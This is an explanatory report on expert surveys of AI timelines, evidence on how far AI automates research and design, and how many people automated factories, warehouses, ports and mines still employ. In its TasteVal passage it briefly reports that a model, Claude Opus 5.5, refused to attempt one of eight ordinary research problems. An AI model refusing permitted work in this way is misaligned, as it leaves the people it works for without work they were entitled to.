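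Most readers see only the earlier date, which is the forecast for HLMI. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) checked twenty articles that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported one of the two forecasts, and six of those gave only the one for HLMI.

### Naming a year or naming a probability

AI Impacts asked half its respondents when HLMI would reach a given probability, and the other half how likely HLMI was within a given number of years. A consistent person's answers would fit the same curve either way, but the two groups' answers differed. In 2016, the group that named years gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the group that gave probabilities put the chance over the same period at 30%.

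Adamczewski published the unprocessed answers from 2023, which differ in the same way.

| Median answer in 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

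For high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the chance within twenty years is 50% in one form of the question and 30% in the other. The survey's most direct answer about the next fifty years is the chance it gives for full automation of labor (FAOL) by 2073, which has a median of 10% and a mean of about 25%. Respondents who were asked for years instead put a 10% chance at 40 years and a 50% chance at 70. A straight line between those points gives about 23% at 50 years, so asking for years rather than a probability more than doubles the median.

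*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) notes that psychologists had seen this effect before, but that there is no clear guidance on which form of the question gives more accurate forecasts, so it averages the two. Averaging is a sensible compromise, but at least one of the two answers must be wrong.

Averaging also hides how divided the researchers are. For the years 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one large cluster of respondents who put the chance of FAOL near zero and another near 100%. The average of about one in three for 2076 is therefore closer to the proportion of researchers who expect FAOL by then than to a shared estimate. Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. In 2016, more than half thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI.

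Adamczewski prefers to pool the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight and take the median, which gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 figure bears directly on the fifty-year question, but it comes from merging two sets of answers that are decades apart, and Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is a better choice here than the mean.

### Forecasting what a panel will say

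A different wording problem arose in 2025, when the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to its LEAP panel. It asked what percentage of panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the best match for actual progress. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The first version of *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* presented this predicted share of panellists as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

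Yarrow Bouchard, a reader, noticed the mismatch, and the blogger titotal showed why it matters in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. A forecast of how a panel will vote mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. Someone who thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and that the panel has a 10% chance of misjudging whether it happened, should put the chance of a vote for "rapid" at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.1, or about 28%. The institute actually asked for a share of the panel, which is even further from a probability. At least one superforecaster, David Mathers, said he had misread the question, and others probably did too, since the scenarios ran to more than three pages.

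The institute corrected its report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the design, arguing that votes can be counted, whereas nobody can objectively score whether progress was "rapid". They added that the disputed question was one of 18. titotal accepts that the error does not invalidate the other findings, but would add a question that asks directly for the chance of rapid progress.

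The same mixing affects LEAP's 2026 question about AGI, in which panellists forecast whether most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It lowers high forecasts. Someone who is 80% sure of AGI and allows for the same 10% chance that the panel misjudges it should answer 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%. The panel may therefore be slightly more confident of AGI than its answers imply, but a few percentage points are small compared with the gap between HLMI and FAOL.

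### Who answers

The benchmark for later surveys dates from 2012 and 2013. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used HLMI to mean a much weaker machine, one that only has to match an ordinary person in most jobs. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. The mean year for a 50% chance was 2081, because a few respondents gave very distant years.

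Müller and Bostrom sent their questionnaire to 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. The response rate was 65% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members are committed to building it, and 10% in the Greek association for AI. The conference group gave 72 of the replies, and its median date was eight to ten years earlier than those of the other groups. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer what he called a biased questionnaire. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three answers, too few to show what the rest thought.

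A different group had been far more sceptical only six years earlier. At a 2006 conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, 41% of voters said machines would need more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never would.

AI Impacts reduced the risk that enthusiasts would be overrepresented by inviting everyone who had published at the chosen venues, paying them, and leaving the topic out of the invitation. In 2016, when 21% replied, Grace and colleagues compared 406 respondents with 399 researchers who had not replied, and found only small differences in citations, seniority, gender and country. In 2023, only 7.6% of respondents had thought extensively about when AI would surpass people. The response rate that year was 15%, compared with 4% for a larger survey by another team, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Enthusiasts probably did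 not dominate the results, although researchers who replied could still have held different opinions from those with similar citations and seniority who did not.

Forecasts can clearly depend on where researchers studied. In 2016, researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave HLMI an even chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who took theirs in North America. Their forecasts for truck driving, which both groups expected to be automated soon, differed by less than half a year. A change in who attends a few conferences could therefore shift the distant dates while barely affecting the near ones.

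Neither AI Impacts nor the Forecasting Research Institute recruited plant engineers or maintenance managers as a group, which is also a weakness for a forecast about production. Existing comparisons suggest that profession makes little difference, but all the groups compared have little first-hand experience of factories. A 2017 survey by Toby Walsh found median dates for HLMI of 2065 among roboticists and 2061 among other AI experts, close to the 2057 that Grace and colleagues had found. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of its panel, reports that only 32 of 408 comparisons between economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy specialists showed a significant difference, not many more than chance would produce.

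### Forecasts that have come due

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. By 1985 they could do very little of it. Forecasts for driverless cars have also been too early. In April 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road the following year, but Tesla had none in service by the end of 2020.

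Müller and Bostrom mention a common suspicion that experts always say human-level AI is about 25 years away. The median in their own survey was 27 or 28 years away, and the 2023 forecast for HLMI was 24. The forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys in between were 45 and 37 years away, which doesn't fit the pattern.

Some more recent forecasts about computer-based work predicted progress later than it came. In 2016 researchers expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT was writing passable ones by the end of 2022. The 2023 respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could produce publishable theorems or solve a long-standing mathematical problem. In 2025 LEAP's median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous questions in mathematics. A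 quarter of the experts said 30% or less, and another quarter said at least 81%. In November 2026 a proof made with AI settled one of these problems, the Riemann hypothesis.

If the experts had spread their 60% chance of a solution by 2040 evenly over the period, they would have given a solution by the end of 2026 less than a 10% chance. The early solution does not prove their forecast wrong, and one surprise of that size could be luck. But luck is a less likely explanation because the same panel, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, also underestimated progress in programming. They expected a score of only 14% in 2026 on very hard coding problems, and a model soon matched their 2030 forecast on one set of those problems.

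Researchers' revisions to their forecasts suggest a similar split between desk work and other work. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2016 survey and those of 2022 and 2023, the expected automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople moved later, while the date for AI researchers moved earlier. Nobody can calculate an error rate from this evidence, because the revisions are changes of opinion rather than outcomes, and failed forecasts like Simon's are famous partly because they failed so badly. The evidence does give some reason to expect that current forecasts for design work are too late, but much less reason to expect the same for production.

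### One year ahead and fifty years ahead

Epoch AI has scored forecasts more systematically. In a survey by the website AI Digest around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of the year. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half of them expected HLMI by 2030.

| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
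|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research problems (RE-Bench) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competitions (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Using a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
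| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecast was close on benchmarks, except in cybersecurity, where some forecasters expected companies to avoid publishing high scores. The other two forecasts were much further off. Revenue was nearly twice the forecast, and public concern was less than a third of it. An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error, but Epoch AI calculates that a forecaster who tripled the true figure of $6.4 billion would still have reached only $19.2 billion.

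These results are good for a one-year forecast, and they count against the idea that progress in AI is entirely unpredictable. In 2017, Grace and colleagues acknowledged that political experts often do worse than crude extrapolation, but they hoped AI would be more predictable because long-run progress in many technologies has been remarkably regular.

If a trend continues, a small error in its estimated rate changes the predicted date of a distant event relatively little. Suppose a forecaster expects some capability to double every year, but it grows by 80% a year instead. After fifty years the forecast is too high by a factor of about 190, yet the capability reaches the predicted level only nine years late. A fifty-year forecast is much more likely to fail because the trend stops, or because the trend never measured the work in question.

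The AI Digest survey cannot help with either of these. Forecasters who expected HLMI before 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. Someone who thinks factories will run without people by 2035 and someone who thinks they never will could both have predicted the 2025 scores, because their disagreement is about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take decades. An important difference between them is how far each treats benchmarks as a measure of progress towards AGI. Even within AI research, a high score on RE-Bench does not establish that AI can do a researcher's job, because the benchmark consists of tidy problems with quick feedback.

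None of the survey's eleven questions was about robots, factories or mines. The closest test for physical production is probably a LEAP forecast whose outcome is not yet known. The median expert expects driverless cars to provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, up from 0.27% in late 2024. To reach that share, companies will have to run machines among people every day, repair them, and deal with whatever happens on the road, so the result will be better evidence about factories than five more years of benchmark scores.

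## How much of the design of new technology can AI do without people?

In AI research, AI now does much of the work of designing and running experiments once people have picked the problem. It is worse at judging which problems are worth picking. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. AI can propose designs for chips, drugs and materials much faster than laboratories can test them, and people still do much of the testing.

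AI research is the best-measured case of AI doing design work, and probably one of the easier ones to automate. Its experiments run on computers, results often come back within hours, and the companies that build the models use them in their own work. If AI still needs people for AI research, it almost certainly also needs them to design a jet engine.

### Choosing a problem

A research project starts with a choice between possible directions, and a poor choice can waste months. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models make this choice as experienced researchers do. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for research on AI safety. For each question, four safety researchers scored the proposals separately from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which a highly confident researcher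 scored one at least two points above the other. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Baig and colleagues estimated that another researcher would pick the favourite 77% of the time. For each proposal, they drew one score at random from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, then checked which proposal scored higher. In the 50 pairs of proposals where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

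With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so Fable 5 may be barely better than chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, and two newer models scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

The right answer in the test is whatever the researchers preferred, a weakness that more pairs would not fix. Nobody carried out the projects to see which went better, and the researchers' agreement was only 53% before the discussions and the filtering. A model with better judgement than theirs would therefore lose marks when it disagreed with them. But it should still agree with them on the clear cases, which are the ones Baig and colleagues kept, so poor judgement seems the more likely explanation for scores near chance. Some of the shortfall may come from a narrower fault, since Fable 5 reached 69% on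 pairs that answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues found signs that models give too much weight to how well a proposal fits the question.

Models seem to do better at choosing the next step in a project already under way. According to the blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic compared the next steps proposed by AI in real research sessions with the researchers' own. Claude Opus 4.7's proposal was better in 50% of cases, and Claude Mythos's in 60%. In practice, people still do most of the planning. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that high-level planning was only a small part of what OpenAI's agents did, and that they spent much of their time on coding, evaluations, troubleshooting and monitoring experiments.

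AI may also change which problems people choose. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites an analysis by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. One suspected reason is that AI works best in fields that already have plenty of data.

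Bazzichi and colleagues' own economic model suggests that competition could have a similar effect on firms. AI makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, which often fails but pays well when it succeeds. But AI also helps competitors replace each invention sooner, so a radical invention is profitable for less time. Under some conditions, firms become more ambitious as AI takes over the first research tasks, then more cautious once its share of tasks passes a threshold. This result is theoretical, but it means that automating more research would not necessarily produce more radical technology.

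### Designing experiments and judging results

AI does far better once someone has chosen the problem. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each participant described an experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran it on a single data-centre chip and reported the results. The participant then chose the next experiment. This tests the choice of experiments separately from programming skill. Each attempt could use 40 hours of chip time over at most five days.

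Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts tried each problem, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and models were compared with the best expert attempt. If the best expert reached a given score in 40 hours of chip time and a model reached it in 20, the model was twice as efficient. By this measure the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It refused to attempt one of the eight problems, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changes the figure.

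The comparison favored the humans in one respect, because it used the best human attempt but the average of a model's runs. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including chip time and pay.

On TasteVal, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The quality of their final results has not accelerated in the same way, doubling about every 15 months since 2023. Models are reaching an expert's result sooner and sooner, but their lead at the end of the 40 hours is growing much more slowly. Forecasts of the future of research based on TasteVal therefore differ greatly depending on which trend they extrapolate.

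Experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. The strongest began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any one-off improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random starting point, so it could easily mistake luck for progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions. Most tuned an existing recipe or combined known methods, and none contained a component new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either; 20% of their submissions tuned an existing recipe, 72% combined known methods and 8% changed the structure of a known method. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for an invention, so the test is weak evidence about whether AI can invent.

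Real research also lacks the reliable score that TasteVal supplies after each experiment. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score, so the models had to judge whether they were improving. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell by about half, from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. With only four problems, the drop could be due to chance. The experts did not attempt this harder version, and they might have slowed down too.

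### Carrying out whole tasks

TasteVal leaves out the programming and the choice of problem. OpenAI has measured how often its agents complete research tasks in the company's everyday work. In October 2026, they completed 46% of the tasks that OpenAI estimated would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) explains that the success rate covers only tasks that researchers chose to give to an agent.

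Researchers presumably don't hand over work they expect agents to get wrong, so the success rate for all two-to-four-hour research tasks is probably below 46%. They are also likely to hand over harder tasks as agents improve, in which case the rise from 23% understates the progress.

AI agents' success varies widely between kinds of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code for running finished models. Monitoring mostly means noticing when a number goes wrong. Code that runs a model for millions of users has to be fast and fit a large existing system, and a small mistake can spoil it.

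The agents often needed help with longer tasks in the six months before OpenAI's report of September 2026. Among successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, more than half required someone to intervene at least once, eWeek reports. The Rundown AI points out that the report's success rates leave out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which makes the rates harder to interpret. OpenAI's researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but they also had more computing power, and nobody can say how much of the increase came from the agents.

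An agent that succeeds at about half of its tasks would rarely complete a project of several tasks without people. If a project consists of five such tasks and the agent has an independent 46% chance of success at each, it completes all five only 2% of the time. At 79%, it would do so 31% of the time. These odds improve a lot if the agent can tell when it has failed and try again, so the weakness at judging results that Jaffe and Sherburn found matters for the whole project.

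The agents are not especially cheap either. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, and Udinmwen reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. An expert paid the hourly rate in TasteVal would earn about $950 in an eight-hour day. OpenAI evidently thinks the agents are worth the money, but for now it pays for them as well as its researchers.

### How much faster research becomes

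An AI agent that fails at half its tasks can still speed up a company's researchers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the size of this effect at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how a small METR team spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. The team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

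The estimate depends mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3 or 3.

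METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of twice the old rate, which means AI makes progress roughly 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers.

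METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This matters more for full automation than the doubling does, because a company can double its pace while still needing people at every step. Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but whether it compounds depends on the steps that AI cannot yet do.

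None of these studies tests how well AI decides what to build. TASTE comes closest, since choosing which proposal to fund is a similar decision. Choosing well counts as labour, not just goal-setting, when a bad choice would waste the work that follows.

### Chips, drugs and materials

Chip design resembles AI research more than most engineering does, because nearly everything before manufacture happens on a computer. At Google, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues trained a system to arrange the memory blocks on a chip (*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, 2021). The system did this in under six hours, while engineers could take months. Engineers still decided what the chip should do, described its circuits and took the layout through the remaining checks.

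In a later example from Google, AI changed the circuit itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The system uses language models to rewrite a piece of code repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best. People had picked the circuit, supplied the original code and set up the automatic scoring, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the new version was correct. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *AlphaEvolve* that ordinary design software used later in the process found the same improvement independently.

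AI has advanced furthest in the early steps of drug design. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a protein involved in a fatal lung-scarring disease, and then to generate molecules that would block that protein. About eighteen months after starting, it had a candidate drug, now called rentosertib. Chemists made and tested the molecules in the laboratory, and doctors gave the drug to patients. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial in people with the disease, which treated 71 patients for twelve weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 with a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to settle whether the drug works. Getting from the candidate to this result took longer than getting from the first idea to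 the candidate.

Studies that Bazzichi and colleagues review suggest that expertise still matters a good deal in drug discovery, where AI speeds up work most on moderately novel drugs and in firms that know enough to weed out its false leads. They also cite a materials science study in which generative AI could not handle complicated questions that needed specialist knowledge, but that study dates from 2023 and is weak evidence about current models.

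In some laboratories, robots also run the experiments. The best-known example is the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes inorganic powders. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them in furnaces and examine the product with X-rays. Software identifies the product from the X-ray pattern, and if the recipe has failed, it proposes another. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. People had built the laboratory and set the criteria for selecting the targets from databases of computed materials.

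Other chemists then checked the results by hand. In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded that the A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They thought the software had misread X-ray patterns and that many of the supposedly new compounds were disordered versions of known ones. The robots had done the physical work well enough, but as in TasteVal, the machines were weakest at judging what a result meant, and experts had to find the errors.

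*GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a newer experiment, in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected a language model to a robotic laboratory to make proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed batches of experiments, Ginkgo's robots carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different mixtures, the test protein cost 40% less to make than the previous best. People still handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures. They had also chosen a problem that suits robots, with small liquid samples and a result that an instrument can read, and the work covered only one protein.

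### Why testing falls behind

If AI speeds up the invention of ideas more than the testing of them, untested ideas accumulate. A September 2026 survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 scientists in the US and UK suggests that this is happening. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that nearly half used it every day. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

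A laboratory's backlog can grow even when it tests more hypotheses than it used to. Suppose it thinks of ten hypotheses a week and tests all ten. If AI then helps it think of twenty and test twelve, its backlog grows by eight a week. The survey results are therefore compatible with a real increase in output. They also depend on scientists' own impressions, and some of the extra hypotheses may not be worth testing. AI seems to have helped a quarter of the scientists with their backlog, perhaps by making analysis faster or by ruling out weak ideas early.

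The imbalance is extreme in materials. Merchant, Batzner and colleagues used AI to predict about 380,000 new stable crystals (*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, 2023). The A-Lab attempted 58 compounds in 17 days, or about 3.4 a day. At that rate, one such laboratory would take about 300 years to try all the predicted crystals, and a thousand would take less than four months. Money and robots could remove this bottleneck, at least for crystals that robots can make.

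Adding laboratories does not shorten a test that takes a fixed time. A twelve-week drug trial lasts twelve weeks however many clinics take part, and an engineer who wants to see how a bearing wears over a year may have to run it for a year. Work that depends on earlier results has a similar limit. Jaffe and Sherburn make this point about chips, noting that a bigger cluster allows more experiments in each round of learning but not the many rounds that a long series of experiments allows.

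AI can reduce the number of tests by choosing better candidates. If one candidate in a hundred works, a laboratory needs a hundred tests on average for each success. If AI raises the proportion to one in ten, the laboratory needs ten. Bazzichi and colleagues review economic models in which AI ranks molecules, materials or designs before expensive testing. But testing would still limit design unless the ranking improved as fast as the number of ideas that people and AI want to test grows.

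### Where simulation can replace a test

A simulation is a good substitute for a test when engineers know the rules that govern the product and can compute their effects quickly. Digital circuits meet both conditions fairly well. Designers build them so that each signal counts as a one or a zero, and software can check the logic of a design before anyone makes the chip. Heat and small manufacturing flaws are harder to predict, which is one reason engineers still test the first chips from the factory.

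Even when the rules for judging a design are known, applying them can take too long. Google's system for arranging memory blocks learned from a quick approximation, based on measures such as the length and crowding of the wires, because fully evaluating each layout would have been far too slow. A design can do well on the approximation but worse in the full evaluation, so a person or a program has to run the slower check on the best candidates.

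In other fields the rules themselves are incomplete. The predictions behind the A-Lab's targets assumed that each element had its own place in the crystal, and a faster computer would not have corrected that assumption. In real materials elements often share places, and according to Leeman and colleagues that is why many of the predicted compounds turned out to be already known.

AI can sometimes learn from past experiments what nobody can calculate from first principles. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, often gives in minutes an answer that used to take months in a laboratory. It learned from roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out by experiment. It has also created new laboratory work. Hill and Stein, cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that after AlphaFold's second version came out, basic research on proteins with previously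 unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

TasteVal measures how far prediction can replace experiments in AI research, where everything is already on a computer. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and from earlier results in the same project. A naive forecaster would assume that the next score will equal the last one. A perfect forecaster would still make some errors, because identical experiments give slightly different scores. The best models' accuracy is about halfway between the two, and if the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030. By then a researcher might skip many routine experiments, but would still have to run those with surprising results, which are hard to identify in advance.

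Medicine is harder because the most important result may be one that nobody thought to simulate. If a drug causes a dangerous side effect in one patient in 10,000, researchers must give it to about 30,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A simulation could replace those patients only if it included the mechanism behind the side effect, and researchers often discover that mechanism because patients fell ill.

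Slow wear also makes machines slow to test. Engineers shorten tests by running a battery hotter than normal or charging it more often, then calculate how long it would last in ordinary use. They assume that heat speeds up the same chemical reactions that would eventually ruin the battery at normal temperatures. With a new type of battery, nobody can be sure of this until some have aged in ordinary use.

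## How much production can run without people, and at what cost?

The most automated plants run for hours or even weeks with nobody on the floor, but they still employ people to load materials, change set-ups and repair machines. Across the rest of the economy, cost is currently a bigger obstacle to automation than robots' ability. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do about three quarters of physical tasks in the US in at least some setting, but are cost-competitive for only 0.3% of job tasks. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calculates that a robot could pay for itself in six weeks. Most of the difference between these results comes from how fast the robot works and how much supervision it needs, and less from its price.

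### Factories with the lights off

Manufacturers call a factory "dark" or "lights-out" if its machines run with nobody on the floor, but this often applies to only part of the day or part of the process. In a machine shop, for example, workers may spend the day clamping metal blanks to pallets, changing worn cutters and checking the first parts of each batch. The machines then cut the blanks overnight. If the day shift lasts eight hours, two thirds of the machine hours are unattended, but people have loaded every part.

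The best-known dark factory belongs to Fanuc, a Japanese company whose robots have built other robots near Mount Fuji since 2001. Fanuc has said that the plant can run unsupervised for up to 30 days. A plant with no human labour would also have to restock and repair itself after that.

Popular accounts of dark factories tend to understate how many people work in them. Many describe a Philips factory in the Netherlands where 128 robots make electric razors and the only people are nine quality inspectors. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the factory had several dozen workers per shift, about a tenth as many as a Philips plant in China that did similar work by hand. Both figures may be right if the nine were only the inspectors at the end of the line.

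Output claims also need checking. According to widely shared reports, Xiaomi's automated phone factory in Beijing makes one phone every second, day and night. That would be about 31.5 million phones a year, but the company puts the factory's capacity at about ten million.

Most of the robots in such factories cannot adapt to much. Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026) notes that the large majority of industrial robots follow a script or a human operator. A welding arm makes the same joint on thousands of car frames, and engineers must reprogram it when the car changes. Rivière and Denain describe one view that manufacturers have already given the repetitive tasks to narrow machines and the thinking to people, so more dexterous robots would add little. Others expect general robots to bring automation to small firms that cannot afford a custom assembly line.

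Chip plants are among the most automated factories. Sealed pods of silicon wafers travel on overhead rails between machines, and software routes each pod. But TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, said in 2024 that its three planned plants in Arizona would directly employ about 6,000 people. Many workers in such plants are technicians and engineers who maintain equipment, adjust processes and trace defects.

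TSMC expected to invest more than $65 billion in the three plants, or nearly $11 million per job. At $150,000 per employee, staff would cost $0.9 billion a year, compared with $6.5 billion a year to write off the plants over ten years. The owner therefore gains more from keeping the machines running than from cutting staff, so it may keep technicians long after robots could replace most of them.

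### Warehouses, ports and mines

Amazon has deployed more than a million robots in its warehouses, most of them with limited autonomy, according to Rivière and Denain. One of the more capable is Vulcan, a fixed arm that retrieves and stores items at close to human speed. It works in an area without people and signals for help when it cannot handle an item. Boston Dynamics' Stretch robot apparently unloads heavy boxes from containers faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the container.

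More robots also mean more repair work. Amazon's next-generation robotic warehouse needs 30% more people in some roles, according to *Physical AI*, an investor's overview of the industry (Palihapitiya, 2026). Amazon has said that these are maintenance and engineering roles. It planned to employ 2,500 people at the first such warehouse, in Shreveport, Louisiana. Total employment there is probably lower than it would have been without the new robots. Amazon estimated in internal documents, reported by the New York Times in October 2025, that the new technology had reduced the site's workforce by a quarter.

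At the automated container terminal in Qingdao, China, driverless vehicles carry containers between ships and the yard, and operators watch the cranes from a control room. When the terminal opened in 2017, its managers said nine people could do work that had taken 60. That figure covers only the people who handle a ship's cargo, and ports generally also need mechanics, planners and dockworkers who fasten and release containers. In a survey that McKinsey published in 2018, automated ports had cut their operating costs by 15% to 35%, but their productivity had fallen by 7% to 15%.

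Mining companies run thousands of driverless haul trucks made by Caterpillar and Komatsu. Rivière and Denain call this one of the most mature uses of autonomous heavy machinery. A mine without drivers still needs many other workers. Rio Tinto designed its Gudai-Darri iron ore mine in Western Australia around driverless trucks, trains and drills, but when it approved the project in 2018, it expected about 600 permanent jobs there. Workers have to repair trucks, conveyors and crushers on site, while other staff can supervise the machines from an office in Perth, more than a thousand kilometres away.

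These numbers are not directly comparable, because each company decides whom to count and can easily leave out contractors. They do suggest that automation removes drivers, pickers and machine operators long before it removes the people who keep the machines running.

### Humanoid robots at work

Humanoid robots are supposed to fill the remaining gaps, because they can use the tools, stairs and workbenches that people use. So far they have done a few narrow jobs. In November 2025 Figure, an American robot maker, reported that its humanoids had run for about 1,250 hours over eleven months at a BMW factory in South Carolina, loading more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. That month Agility Robotics said that its humanoid had moved 100,000 plastic crates at a warehouse in Georgia since mid-2024. That is about 200 crates a day, which one person could probably move in an hour or two.

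The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoid robots to plug connectors into battery packs. The company claims the robots work at human speed and succeed 99% of the time. Rivière and Denain find this notable because the connectors hang from cables that twist and sag. In an hour-long parcel-sorting demonstration, Figure's robot was more than 95% accurate but about four times slower than an average worker. Rivière and Denain conclude that a humanoid is rarely the best shape for an industrial robot.

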